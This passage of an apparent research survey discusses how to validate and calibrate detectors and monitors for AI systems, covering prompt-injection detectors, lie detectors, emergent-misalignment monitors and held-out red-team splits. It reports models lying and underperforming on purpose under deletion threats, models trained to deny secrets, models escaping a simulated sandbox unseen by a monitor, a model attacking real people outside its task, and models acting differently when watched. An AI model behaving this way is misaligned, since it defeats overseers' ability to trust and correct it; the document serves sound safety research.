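How far a changed distribution can push the risk depends on the size of the change. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied agents whose tool calls contain fields such as a payment recipient or the body of an email. An attack succeeds when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the detector allows it. They used conformal risk control, which chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

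$$\frac{(\text{violations allowed among } n \text{ calibration fields}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This keeps the expected rate of violations within $\alpha$ for exchangeable data, but it cannot certify any budget below $1/(n+1)$. If the distribution then changes from $P$ to $Q$, the rate is at most $\alpha + \text{TV}(P,Q)$, where TV is the total variation distance. For large shifts, this bound is too loose to be of much practical use. In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to the detector, and the violation rate passed its 2% budget only when the distance reached about 0.41, where the bound allows a rate of 43%.

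Giving each type of field its own threshold helped most. Rahman and colleagues kept thresholds fixed while changing the model or the attacks in eight ways. Separate thresholds stayed within a 2% budget every time, whereas a single threshold set by conformal risk control did so in 57.5% of trials. Payment recipients and other targets are rare, so a single threshold can allow many violations in those fields while the average over all fields stays within budget. Login credentials were rarer still, with at most 22 calibration fields per split, so the researchers could not certify them separately at a 1% budget and had to pool them with other high-risk fields.

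Recalibrating on labelled data from the new conditions restores the formal guarantee, even for a poor detector. On attacks that one of the scores could hardly detect (its AUROC was 0.39), recalibration kept violations at 0.04%, but only by blocking or altering 84% of the harmless fields. Even with a better score on the standard attacks, the agents completed only 9.9% of their tasks when the system rejected every flagged call, compared with 35.1% without a defence. Replacing flagged values with trusted ones raised the completion rate to 25.2%.

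Someone has to notice the shift before recalibrating. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions). This method detected 86.8% of the shifts Leong created, after about 40 new inputs on average with the 100-score window. Most of the shifted inputs were harmful prompts and the reference was benign, so many of these alarms may have reflected a wave of attacks. Because the statistic uses no labels, it cannot distinguish such a wave from a harmless change of topic. Balachandran's proof relies on this ambiguity. On mixed traffic, the shift detector's false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on representative data.

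Leong then tried to correct the thresholds automatically, without new labels. The standard method weights each calibration case by its density in the new data divided by its density in the old. To estimate this ratio, the method trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. For three of four safety classifiers, this classifier separated the two groups perfectly. It therefore rated every calibration case as certainly old, and all the cases got the same minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the correction had no effect, and the system gave no sign that it had failed. Leong then reduced the inputs to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratio, which made the two groups harder to separate. This improved coverage, the share of cases for which the system's set of possible labels included the true one, by 33 percentage points for one safety classifier and 20.5 for another, on the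 only kind of shift that Leong remeasured.

### One threshold for a whole answer

A monitor that checks an answer while the model is writing it can raise a false alarm at any step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* therefore calibrates on complete answers, counting each one as a single false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold. The builder sets the threshold by conformal risk control or by a stricter rule that holds with high probability.

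In tests on mathematical reasoning, this simple monitor detected roughly as many wrong solutions as a more complicated method that fits a statistical model to every step, and it raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution. Both kept false alarms within the target, except for one version of the complicated method. Detection depended far more on the quality of the signal than on the choice of method. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, scores from a model trained to judge each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the confidence of the model that wrote the solution caught about half. All the calibration and test answers came from the same source, so these results do not show how well the threshold would work on new traffic.

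*ConfGuard* (2026) reports that, in a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, a threshold calibrated on separate time windows missed its target false-alarm rate of 5%, but one calibrated over complete histories met it. In simulations, the false-alarm rate was between 2.1% and 3.4% when the calibration machines behaved like the deployed ones. When only the deployed machines switched between operating conditions, the average rose to 4.0%, and one of ten repetitions reached 6.1%.

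### A robot that needed only healthy data

In one robotics study, a detector with settings chosen entirely from normal data did almost as well as one tuned on labelled failures. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026), in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, flew a drone with three state estimators, programs that combine sensor readings to work out how the drone is moving. An estimator can fail when, for example, the light changes or the camera image blurs. The detector measures the power of fluctuations in the estimated velocity above a cut-off frequency. It has two settings, the cut-off frequency and the power threshold.

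The researchers first tuned the cut-off frequency and the threshold for each estimator with labelled failures. They then chose both again using only healthy flight data. They set the cut-off at the frequency above which healthy flight had at most 0.5% of its median total power, and the threshold at the level that 1.5% of healthy data exceeded.

| Estimator | With labels: precision | With labels: recall | Healthy data only: precision | Healthy data only: recall |
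|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLIO (laser) | 84.1% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 56.5% |
| RIO (radar) | 60.7% | 51.2% | 58.1% | 52.5% |
| RoVIO (camera) | 71.5% | 59.9% | 84.3% | 44.7% |

The two approaches have almost the same F1 scores for the laser estimator (0.69 and 0.68) and the radar estimator (0.56 and 0.55). For the camera estimator, the F1 score falls from 0.65 to 0.58.

The method works because the researchers knew one way that failures differ from healthy flight. When the sensors disagree, the estimated velocity becomes jittery, which adds power at high frequencies, where a healthy estimate has almost none. Researchers can therefore use healthy data to choose which frequencies to monitor and treat any substantial power there as suspicious, but nobody knows of an equivalent signal for deception.

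Labelled failures also contributed to this success. Lanegger and colleagues compared the frequencies of healthy and failed estimates before proposing the rule. They also tried a second rule based only on healthy data, which set the cut-off by an absolute level of power, but it performed poorly when checked against the labels. A builder without labels would have had no good reason to prefer one rule to the other. The comparison uses a single 23-minute dataset, so it doesn't test whether the threshold would hold on later flights.

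The camera estimator did worse because it tends to drift slowly instead of failing suddenly. A smooth drift looks like ordinary motion and adds little high-frequency power.

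## Experiments with synthetic failures as a validation set

A builder who has a rough idea of what could go wrong can use synthetic failures as a validation set. The builder fits several candidate detectors to normal data and keeps the one that best separates the synthetic failures from held-out normal cases. Internal scores need no such examples, but most of them did no better than a fixed default detector. Researchers can most easily test whether synthetic failures help choose a good detector on photographs and machine sounds, where they have real anomalies to check the chosen detector against.

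### Altered photographs

*Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (Fung, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure called selection with synthetic anomalies (SWSA). The builder randomly splits a small set of normal images, as few as ten, into two parts and alters the images in one part to make synthetic anomalies. The builder then computes each candidate detector's AUROC on the altered and unaltered images together, and keeps the detector with the highest score.

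Fung and colleagues compared two ways of altering the seeds. CutPaste copies a random patch of an image onto another part of the same image. The other method uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which they took ready-made. It converts two normal images into internal representations $h_1$ and $h_2$, blends them as

$$h_{\text{gen}} = 0.3\,h_1 + 0.7\,h_2,$$

and generates a new image from the blend. The textures and background look realistic, but the object may be malformed. Blending each of ten seeds with each of ten others gives 100 anomalies.

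The test had 329 tasks. In 302 of them, one species of bird or flower was normal and other species were anomalies. In the other 27, from the MVTec-AD and VisA datasets, the normal images showed intact factory products and the anomalies showed defective ones. The candidates were ten pretrained image networks, which each scored an image by its distance to the three most similar normal images. Fung and colleagues evaluated each task against all the anomalies together and, as a harder version, against only the species or defect that was most difficult to detect.

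SWSA reportedly selects the truly best network in seven of eight cases. These cases are probably the eight combinations of four collections and two versions, with results averaged over each collection. SWSA chose the best network much less often on individual tasks. On the easier version, using the diffusion images led to the best network on 109 of 200 bird tasks and 62 of 102 flower tasks, but on only 2 of 15 tasks in MVTec-AD and none of 12 in VisA. Picking at random would succeed on one task in ten. The table gives the average AUROC of the chosen network on the harder version.

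| Collection | Always the largest network | Chosen with diffusion images | Chosen with CutPaste | Chosen with unrelated photographs | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.653 | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.674 | 0.826 |
| Flowers | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.966 | 0.990 |
| MVTec-AD | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.678 | 0.716 | 0.785 |
| VisA | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.636 | 0.752 |

On birds, using either generator's images to choose a network recovered about half of the performance difference between the largest network and the best one. On MVTec-AD, simply choosing the largest network would have worked better than using the synthetic images. Fung and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how one network represents the images. Different species differ in many ways at once, as the diffusion images do, whereas a defective pin on a chip is a small local change, closer to what CutPaste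 produces. Such defects also overlap with normal images, so they are hard to detect anyway.

The unrelated photographs came from Tiny-ImageNet, a general collection of images. Nearly every candidate separated them almost perfectly from the normal images, with an AUROC close to 1, so the resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the true one. A network can easily tell an albatross from a lorry and still confuse two kinds of albatross. On the factory products, selecting with these photographs gave exactly the same results as always choosing the largest network. The prompt-injection probes had the same problem, with validation scores near 1.0 at most layers.

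The difficulty of synthetic anomalies matters more than their number. On the easier bird tasks, the full set of diffusion images put 42 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten networks in the right order, and the five images that were hardest to detect put 41 in the right order on their own. Generated images did not always work better than unrelated photographs, though. When Fung and colleagues used SWSA to choose the wording of text prompts for a different kind of detector, the photographs worked better than images from both generators in three of four comparisons on factory products.

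Fung and colleagues also looked for a mathematical guarantee that a ranking on synthetic anomalies would hold for real ones. They calculated the total variation distance between the synthetic and real validation sets but found no tight bound. They could calculate this distance only because they had the real validation set.

### Scrambled recordings of machines

A probe reads activation vectors, so its builder might alter those vectors directly instead of inventing whole transcripts. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* tests this idea on sound. As already described, choosing among its 208 systems by the variance of their scores on normal recordings gained 2.4 points over random choice. The paper also creates nine kinds of artificial anomaly by rearranging or replacing the vectors that a pretrained audio network computes from normal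 recordings. It tests them on 174 tasks, each involving one type of machine.

The paper compares two ways of scoring a system on these anomalies. One is the ordinary AUROC. The other uses only the means and variances of the scores. If the artificial anomalies outscore normal recordings by $\mu$ on average, and the two groups have variances $V_{\text{out}}$ and $V_{\text{in}}$, Cantelli's inequality gives

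$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\mu^2}{V_{\text{in}} + V_{\text{out}} + \mu^2}.$$

With $\mu = 2$ and both variances equal to 1, the bound is 0.67, while the true AUROC is 0.92 if the scores are normally distributed. The bound is loose, but a builder needs it only to rank systems. It gives the same ranking as Dai and Fan's normalised pseudo discrepancy, because both depend only on $\mu^2/(V_{\text{in}} + V_{\text{out}})$. However, the paper sets the bound to zero when $\mu$ is negative, so a system doesn't get a good result for scoring anomalies far below normal cases.

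The next table shows how many percentage points of AUROC each method lost, on average, compared with the best of the 208 systems. Choosing at random lost 7.93 points and choosing by variance lost 5.53.

| Artificial anomalies | Loss when choosing by the bound | Loss when choosing by AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of different recordings joined together | 8.62 | 8.47 |
| Random noise | 5.36 | 7.89 |
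| Dai and Fan's noise, matched to each feature's mean and variance | 5.67 | 6.29 |
| Each feature taken from a different normal recording | 4.97 | 5.54 |
| Normal recordings made under other operating conditions | 4.41 | 4.80 |
| A mixture of four kinds | 4.33 | 4.28 |

A builder who made synthetic failures by joining recordings would have done worse than by choosing a system at random, and could not have known this from the normal data. When the synthetic failures were random noise, many systems separated them perfectly from the normal data, so their AUROCs tied at 1 and the choice among them was random. The bound could still distinguish those systems because it keeps rising as the gap between the two groups widens. A builder whose validation AUROCs are all near 1 could try the bound instead.

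Some artificial anomalies worked better for choosing a system than labelled anomalies from related machines. The labelled baseline was the system with the best average AUROC on the labelled anomalies of a set of development machines, applied to other machines. Choosing with artificial anomalies that took each feature from a different normal recording beat this baseline by 1.09 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 2.09) when the systems adjusted their scores for how densely packed the normal recordings were. With unadjusted scores, it did 0.66 points worse than the baseline. Using normal recordings from other operating conditions as the anomalies beat the baseline with both kinds of score, but the builder needs to know the conditions under which each recording was made.

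A builder would also have to decide whether to adjust the scores. The bound was a poor guide to this decision, and on the second set of machines it led to the right choice less often than always adjusting the scores did.

### When the generator resembles the test

Synthetic anomalies look most useful when their designer already knows what the real ones are like. In *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection*, Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025) used them to choose among detectors of faulty sounds inside electric cars. They altered spectrograms (plots of the strength of each frequency over time) of healthy recordings to imitate the changes that faults cause. Their test set covered five faults, including whine and wind noise. Models selected using the imitation faults were much better than those selected by the usual criterion, the error in reconstructing healthy sounds.

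The faulty sounds in the test were also synthetic, although the team built them from a model of real recordings and had a jury of acoustics experts check them. The experiment therefore shows that engineers who know what a fault sounds like can choose a detector for it. Kunte and colleagues warn that synthetic anomalies can be misleading if real ones differ much from them.

The results on photographs show how much depends on this match. With the same candidates and the same generator, SWSA beat the largest network by 0.084 on the harder bird tasks but lost to it by 0.046 on MVTec-AD. Researchers who had tested only birds or only MVTec-AD would have recommended or rejected the diffusion images depending on which they chose.

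The choice of generator is also a hyperparameter, and published results often depend on using the best one. In the sound study, the nine kinds of artificial anomaly lost 5.8 points on average when used with the bound. A builder who picked one of the nine blindly could expect to do better than random choice, but slightly worse than choosing by the variance of normal scores, which needs no artificial anomalies. The paper recommends taking each feature from a different recording by default, but it used labelled anomalies to find that this works.

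### Lies told under pressure

Researchers usually make a language model fail by putting it under pressure. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study done with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings from eight families of models. In one setting, the model is told that it will be deleted if its chess rating rises above a limit. It then picks a weak move and claims it was its best. In another, a star marks the wrong answer to a quiz question, and the model chooses that answer and justifies it without mentioning the star.

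To label an answer as a lie, the researchers first ask the question neutrally and record what the model appears to believe. They then ask again under pressure and look for a contradiction. Finally, GPT-5 reviews each candidate using the correct answer and other background information. This review changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% in cases where a model might be favouring its own earlier statements. The review is not fully reliable either. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on between 60% and 100% of examples, depending on the type of lie, and the comparison covered only five or ten examples of each type.

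Wrong labels matter less for choosing a detector if they are random. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the lies and the same share of the honest answers have the wrong label, in a set with equal numbers of both. A detector whose true AUROC is $A$ will then have a measured AUROC of

$$0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(A - 0.5).$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.8 will have measured AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.65. The better detector still ranks first, but the builder needs more data to be sure of the ranking.

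But some of the labelling errors were systematic. When a user hints at an answer, a model sometimes changes its reply by chance, either towards the hint or away from it. Under the original labels, every change towards the hint counted as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A detector that only recognised agreement with the user would have scored well on those labels, and a larger dataset would not have corrected this.

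Hopkins and colleagues used the data to fine-tune Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on both halves. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking the original model. Someone who had validated the detector only on new examples of the training types would have expected 0.95. Holding out whole types of lie gives a more realistic estimate, although it still covers only types that somebody has thought of.

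The detectors transferred between lies that looked alike. Training on a false claim of being unable to draw pictures with text characters helped the detector recognise deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Combining more types of lie did not improve performance on new types, and most of the improvement from adding examples came within the first 400. This suggests that a few hundred examples of an unfamiliar lie would be more useful in a validation set than another 10,000 of a familiar one.

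Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer. The model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case it can't report that it followed the star. Some of the "lies" may be reflexes with no intent to mislead. Or the pressure may have changed what the model believes, so that its answer is sincere.

### Models trained to lie

Another method is to train the failure into a model, producing what researchers call a model organism. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of model organisms and found that most came with little evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it said. The models' creators had usually checked only that the unwanted behaviour appeared.

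Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models. Each one reasons openly about a secret in its chain of thought (the text it writes before answering) but denies the secret in its answer. For example, one group infers the user's gender and adapts its advice accordingly, but denies knowing the gender. To confirm that the models held these beliefs, the researchers gave them new tasks that didn't ask about the beliefs but where the beliefs would affect the answer.

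They then compared detectors on two kinds of lie, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the share of honest answers that pass. Guessing scores 0.5. When ordinary models lied because a prompt led them to, the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On lies instilled by training, a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method fell to 0.52, and a detector that asks unrelated follow-up questions fell to 0.50. A probe applied after the question "Did you lie?" fell less, to 0.65.

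These three detectors differed by at most 0.04 on prompted lies, so a builder with only those lies would have had little reason to prefer one. On the trained models, one detector was clearly better than the others, though still poor. The researchers also prompted ordinary models to keep the secret about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on these models and failed only when the behaviour came from training. The other two detectors failed in both cases, so the unfamiliar type of secret was enough to make them fail.

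A language model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. This detector had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had also used the chain of thought to confirm the lies. They point out that any proof that a model is lying must show that it believes the contrary, which is already a form of lie detection. Validation sets can therefore contain only lies that some method can expose, and a detector's TPR on them probably overstates its TPR on lies that nobody has managed to verify.

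Examples labelled honest can also contain false statements. Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in many of the experiments with deception probes, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar misconduct on 17% to 27% of Cooney and colleagues' questions, although nobody had trained it to have such goals or behave that way. A builder who labelled every answer from the unmodified model as honest would therefore calibrate the detector on some false statements.

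### Checkpoints from harmful fine-tuning

Synthetic failures have worked better where researchers could measure the failure directly. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to detect this during training. They deliberately caused the failure by fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful datasets, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps.

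The monitor starts from seven directions in the original model's activations, one for each of seven traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find a direction, the researchers compare the average activation under prompts that express the trait with the average under prompts that contradict it. At checkpoint $k$, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations to get $\bar h^{(k)}$, and measure the movement along each direction $d_t$:

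$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t.$$

A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, uses these seven numbers to predict how often the model will give misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. GPT-4o judges the answers, so each checkpoint has a measured rate to compare with the prediction.

The researchers chose the layer without any examples of the failure. They added the trait directions to the model's activations at different layers, measured how much its answers changed, and preferred a layer where the effect was strong but the text stayed coherent. This method tests whether a direction influences behaviour, which is closer to the monitor's purpose than what most internal scores measure. It requires directions that the builder already believes are relevant.

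The researchers used deliberately misaligned checkpoints to set the alarm level. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, three of them harmful or partly harmful and one harmless, and repeated each run with three random seeds. In cross-validation, they left out the runs with one seed, fitted the monitor to the others and tested it on those left out. The results informed their choice of a 6% threshold. The monitor raises an alarm when it predicts a misalignment rate above this threshold, and a checkpoint counts as dangerous when its measured rate is above it. Raising the threshold would therefore change both which checkpoints count as failures and how readily the monitor raises an alarm.

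On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. In a further test, the team fine-tuned each model on dangerous sports advice and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints. It flagged 0.9% of safe ones, although the harmless training had also changed the activations considerably.

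This success depended on having suitable misaligned examples. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all three datasets of harmful professional advice from an enlarged calibration set, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the dangerous sports advice, it missed 68.0%. On one model, Mistral, it missed 1.9% even then, because other datasets had made that model clearly misaligned. The calibration failures apparently did not need to cover the same subjects as the new ones, as long as some were severe enough.

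Cross-validation over seeds could not test how well the monitor handled other changes, since every seed used the same datasets and training method. With full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the AUROC stayed above 0.92, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints at the original threshold. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. A simpler linear method missed 34.5%, although on the original models it had missed 16.6% and the random forest only 1.8%. A builder who chose between them using the original models would therefore have picked the worse method for the Qwen model. Fitting the random forest to the Qwen model's own misaligned checkpoints reduced its misses to 16.4%. For models that were misaligned before fine-tuning, even recalibration did not produce a reliable monitor.

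### Whether the examples are strategic deception

Researchers can identify a misaligned checkpoint from its answers, but they might not be able to identify a deceptive model this way. Smith and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will think. An observer has to change the circumstances to tell the two apart. For example, a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may just have learned that whining works, and this is more likely if it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can vary a model's prompt in the same way, but few deception datasets include such checks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called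 Alice is probably closer to a reflex than to planned deception.

The model may also be role-playing. One test from the MASK benchmark casts it as a secret agent who must tell the president whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included stage directions about its posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

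Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may have been sincere, in which case a lie detector should not flag it.

These objections affect the choice of detector as well as the estimate of its performance. Smith and colleagues note that a detector could recognise strategic deception perfectly and fail to respond to reflexes. A builder who validated on reflexes would then discard that detector. They think training models to lie doesn't remove the problem, because training shapes what a model does but doesn't determine what it believes. Researchers can try to plant a belief by training on documents that assert it, but they must then check whether the model has adopted it, using the same methods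 as for any other model.

Researchers who remain hopeful often look for lies (statements the model itself believes to be false) instead of deception. For many plain facts, they can test what a model believes by asking it in several neutral ways. Hopkins and colleagues use this approach because they think something has gone wrong if a model contradicts its neutral answers, whatever one calls it. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising but expect role-play and changed beliefs to cause the same trouble as they do in detecting deception.

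Cooney and colleagues think current lie detection methods cannot establish with high confidence what a model believes, but they still find it plausible that lie detectors could give auditors a fallible signal to combine with others. Across 31 models, all their detectors worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), by staff at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a February 2026 meeting where about 25 researchers discussed better test sets. They considered simple transcripts of instructed deception too easy or too unrealistic to be informative. Their favourite proposal was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team tries to catch it. Almost all of them agreed that anyone who evaluates a detector must explain how they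 know that the model was lying.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones, though they don't predict that the detectors will fail. The more hopeful researchers have not shown that this can be tested. The disagreement matters a great deal to a developer who wants to treat the absence of flags as evidence that a model isn't scheming, but less to one who wants to catch false reports of any kind, since an unplanned false report can harm a user as much as a planned one.

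### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-labelled synthetic failure may differ from a real one because the model recognises the situation as a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests.

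If a builder takes the failures from staged scenarios and the benign cases from real traffic, a probe could also get a high AUROC by recognising which cases are staged. It would then miss failures in real use. Including harmless runs of the same staged scenarios would expose the problem, much as clean twins did for the prompt-injection probes.

The model may also change its behaviour. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) give the results behind AISI's December 2026 warning that models are becoming harder to monitor, and report that some changes came faster than they had expected. One finding, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), was that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

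An experiment in the same article suggests that a set of synthetic failures can quickly become outdated. AISI instructed models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A builder who had estimated the monitor's TPR from the earlier models' attempts would have overestimated it for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 also refused to try in 64% of runs, so it supplied fewer examples per run.

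Builders can't rely on discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic looks for unspoken suspicion in its models' internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, it connected such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. But the company gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour, as the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, so a builder cannot correct for the effect.

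A failure can still be a useful example if the model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model attacked real people outside the task during one of AISI's security tests. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

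A builder can use test runs in which the model misbehaves as failures in a validation set. Clean test runs are less dependable as benign examples, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may get different detector scores in ordinary work.

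## Evidence from held-out red-team sets and a few real failures

A builder who stages failures learns how well a detector handles the failures they thought of. A red team's attacks come from other people, so they may include some the builder didn't anticipate. Whether those attacks are new to the detector depends on how the builder splits them between training and validation.

### Random splits and splits by type

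Suppose a red team writes 40 attacks of each of five types, and each type has its own stock phrase. Detector A memorises the phrases it sees in training. Detector B responds to something that all attacks share and catches 70% of them. Both have the same false positive rate. If the builder trains on a random half of the 200 attacks and tests on the rest, every phrase appears in both halves, so A catches all 100 test attacks and B catches about 70. If the builder trains on four types and tests on the fifth, A catches none of the 40 attacks and B catches about 28. The random split favours A, although A would miss every attack of a sixth type.

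*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect on probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only benign text, so a probe could do well just by recognising where a prompt came from. With a random split, a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On a small Qwen model it fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

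Holding out one dataset may not be enough if a very similar one stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content. The probe's accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time, but 44.6% when he held out both. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by at most one point more than holding out single datasets. Builders who worry about entirely new kinds of attack should therefore hold out whole categories.

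These tests can also guide the choice of layer, though not very reliably. For each of five layers, the table compares performance on BIPIA, a dataset of instructions planted in emails, tables and code, with average performance on the other 16 datasets (two of the 18 are merged). Fomin held out each dataset when testing on it.

| Layer | Average accuracy, other 16 datasets | Accuracy, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|
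| 31 | 81.7% | 63.1% |
| 27 | 82.7% | 59.9% |
| 25 | 81.0% | 14.2% |
| 23 | 80.8% | 7.9% |
| 19 | 80.4% | 7.4% |

A builder who had never seen BIPIA and picked the layer with the highest average would have chosen layer 27, which does nearly as well on BIPIA as the best layer. But the averages differ by little more than two points, and a builder who thought that too small to matter could have picked a layer that misses most of BIPIA's attacks. The comparison also slightly favours choosing by average, because the probes used to compute the averages were trained partly on BIPIA.

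Results vary so much between held-out datasets that an average over a few of them is imprecise. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn and found that a probe's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across them, compared with 0.01 across random splits. With a standard deviation of 0.28, the average over five held-out types would have a standard error of about 0.13. Testing every candidate on the same types removes some of this noise. An average can also hide a type that the detector almost never catches, as happened with the jailbreak detectors.

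Some detectors do work on kinds of failure that were left out of their training. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes on four kinds of error planted in worked problems, such as a wrong unit or a number that was off by one, and tested them on a fifth. Across five models, the AUROC was above 0.91 for every held-out kind. The probes had a slight advantage because they used the layers that had done best when all five kinds were in training. Planted errors in similar problems may also have more in common than different kinds of deception do.

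### New applications and ready-made detectors

A builder who downloads a finished detector has to check its training data before treating any public test set as held out. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on BIPIA and on the tool outputs of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks) and τ-bench (customer service). The table shows the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught at a 1% FPR.

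| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

The detectors' ranking on BIPIA did not predict their ranking on AgentDojo (rank correlation 0.01). The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was only 0.28, although Horizon-Labs came first on both. The results overstate every detector's performance, because Liu set each threshold on the same benign cases he used for testing.

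PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught those attacks no more often than the ones missing from its training data (52.1% against 55.8%). The form of the training examples apparently mattered more than the wording of the attacks, so a validation set should hold out formats as well as phrases.

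False alarms were easier to predict, as the detectors' FPR rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench had a correlation of 0.67. But false-alarm rates on ordinary text were a poor predictor of those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of emails and web pages, compared with 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 67% of τ-bench's.

The threshold has to be tested in the same way as the detector. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticise published evaluations that tune a separate threshold for each dataset, which nobody could do for an attack that has not happened yet. They use held-out data to choose the threshold with the highest F1 score at a false positive rate of at most 1%, and apply it to all 16 of their benchmarks.

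### How tuning uses up a validation set

Even a well-divided validation set becomes less informative each time the builder uses it to make a choice. The top score is partly luck, as with the deception probes. If 20 detectors each have a true detection rate of 80% and their errors are independent, the best of them on 60 held-out failures will appear to catch about 90%. The builder may also read the missed attacks and adjust the detector to catch them, which amounts to training on the set.

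Small sets are least dependable for choosing a probe when the probes perform poorly, which is when the builder most needs help. In the split-half test by Natarajan and colleagues, the choice of probe was least stable on datasets with low AUROCs.

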